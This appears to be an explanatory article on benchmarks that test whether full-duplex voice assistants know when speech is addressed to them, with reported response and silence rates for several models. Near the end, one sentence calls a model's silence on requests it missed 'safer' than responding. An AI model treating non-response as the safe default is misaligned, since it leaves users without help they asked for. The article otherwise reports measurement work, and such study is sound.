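Researchers have begun to test whether conversational models avoid answering when they shouldn't. Many of these tests concern full-duplex models, which can listen while they speak. *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5* (2025) interrupts a model mid-answer. Two of its four situations, as *JoyAI-Talker* (2026) explains, involve speech that is not meant for the model: the user turns to somebody else ("Hey Grandma...") or there is speech in the background. In both, the model should carry on with its answer.

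| Model in 2025 | User talks to somebody else | Speech in the background |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Carried on in 99% of cases | Replied to it in 70% |
| Amazon's Nova Sonic | Carried on in 90% | Carried on in 98% |
| GPT-4o | Replied to it in 91% | Replied to it in 93% |

Gemini's results show that a model can handle one kind of irrelevant speech almost perfectly and fail badly with another. Newer models have replaced the versions in the table, so it is weak evidence of how Google's or OpenAI's products behave now.

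*Duplex-MPE* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) sets a task closer to conversation in a living room. It uses 2,000 conversations, created with synthetic voices, between three or four people and an assistant called Aria. In each conversation, somebody asks Aria for something that nobody else resolves. Elsewhere, people mention Aria, talk to each other or think aloud. Each conversation has two versions, one in which the request names Aria and one in which only the context shows who should answer.

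In September 2026, the test covered eight models with publicly available weights. When the request named Aria, the share of moments in which they correctly stayed silent ranged from 4% for PersonaPlex, which talked almost constantly, to 93% for MiniCPM-o 4.5. MiniCPM-o spoke after 95.5% of the requests to Aria and only 4.0% of those to another person or device, but fewer than half of its answers were correct.

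A high score for silence can also be misleading, because a system that never replied would get a perfect one. Freeze-Omni stayed silent in 82% of the moments when it should have, but it started a new reply to fewer than 2% of the requests that named Aria. Like a false-wake rate, a silence score is informative only alongside the share of real requests that the system accepts.

The name itself made no clear difference to how often any of the eight models spoke. Ma and colleagues also gave Gemini 3.1 Pro written transcripts with the speakers labelled. It responded to 94.7% of the requests that named Aria but only 30.4% of those that did not. So even with the correct words and speakers, a strong language model missed most requests whose addressee it had to work out from context. In those cases it stayed silent, which is safer than acting on somebody else's conversation.

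In *DuplexAct-Bench*, Xing, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested 12 full-duplex systems on 1,290 English and Chinese trials, including some where the system should stay silent. They conclude that current systems are far from reliable at judging when to take part. The quality of what a model said often did not match how well it timed its speech.

None of these benchmarks tests Alexa+ or Gemini for Home as people use them, with the products' own microphones, time limits and filters. Amazon and Google have the recordings to measure how often follow-up listening picks up speech not meant for the assistant, but neither has published a figure.
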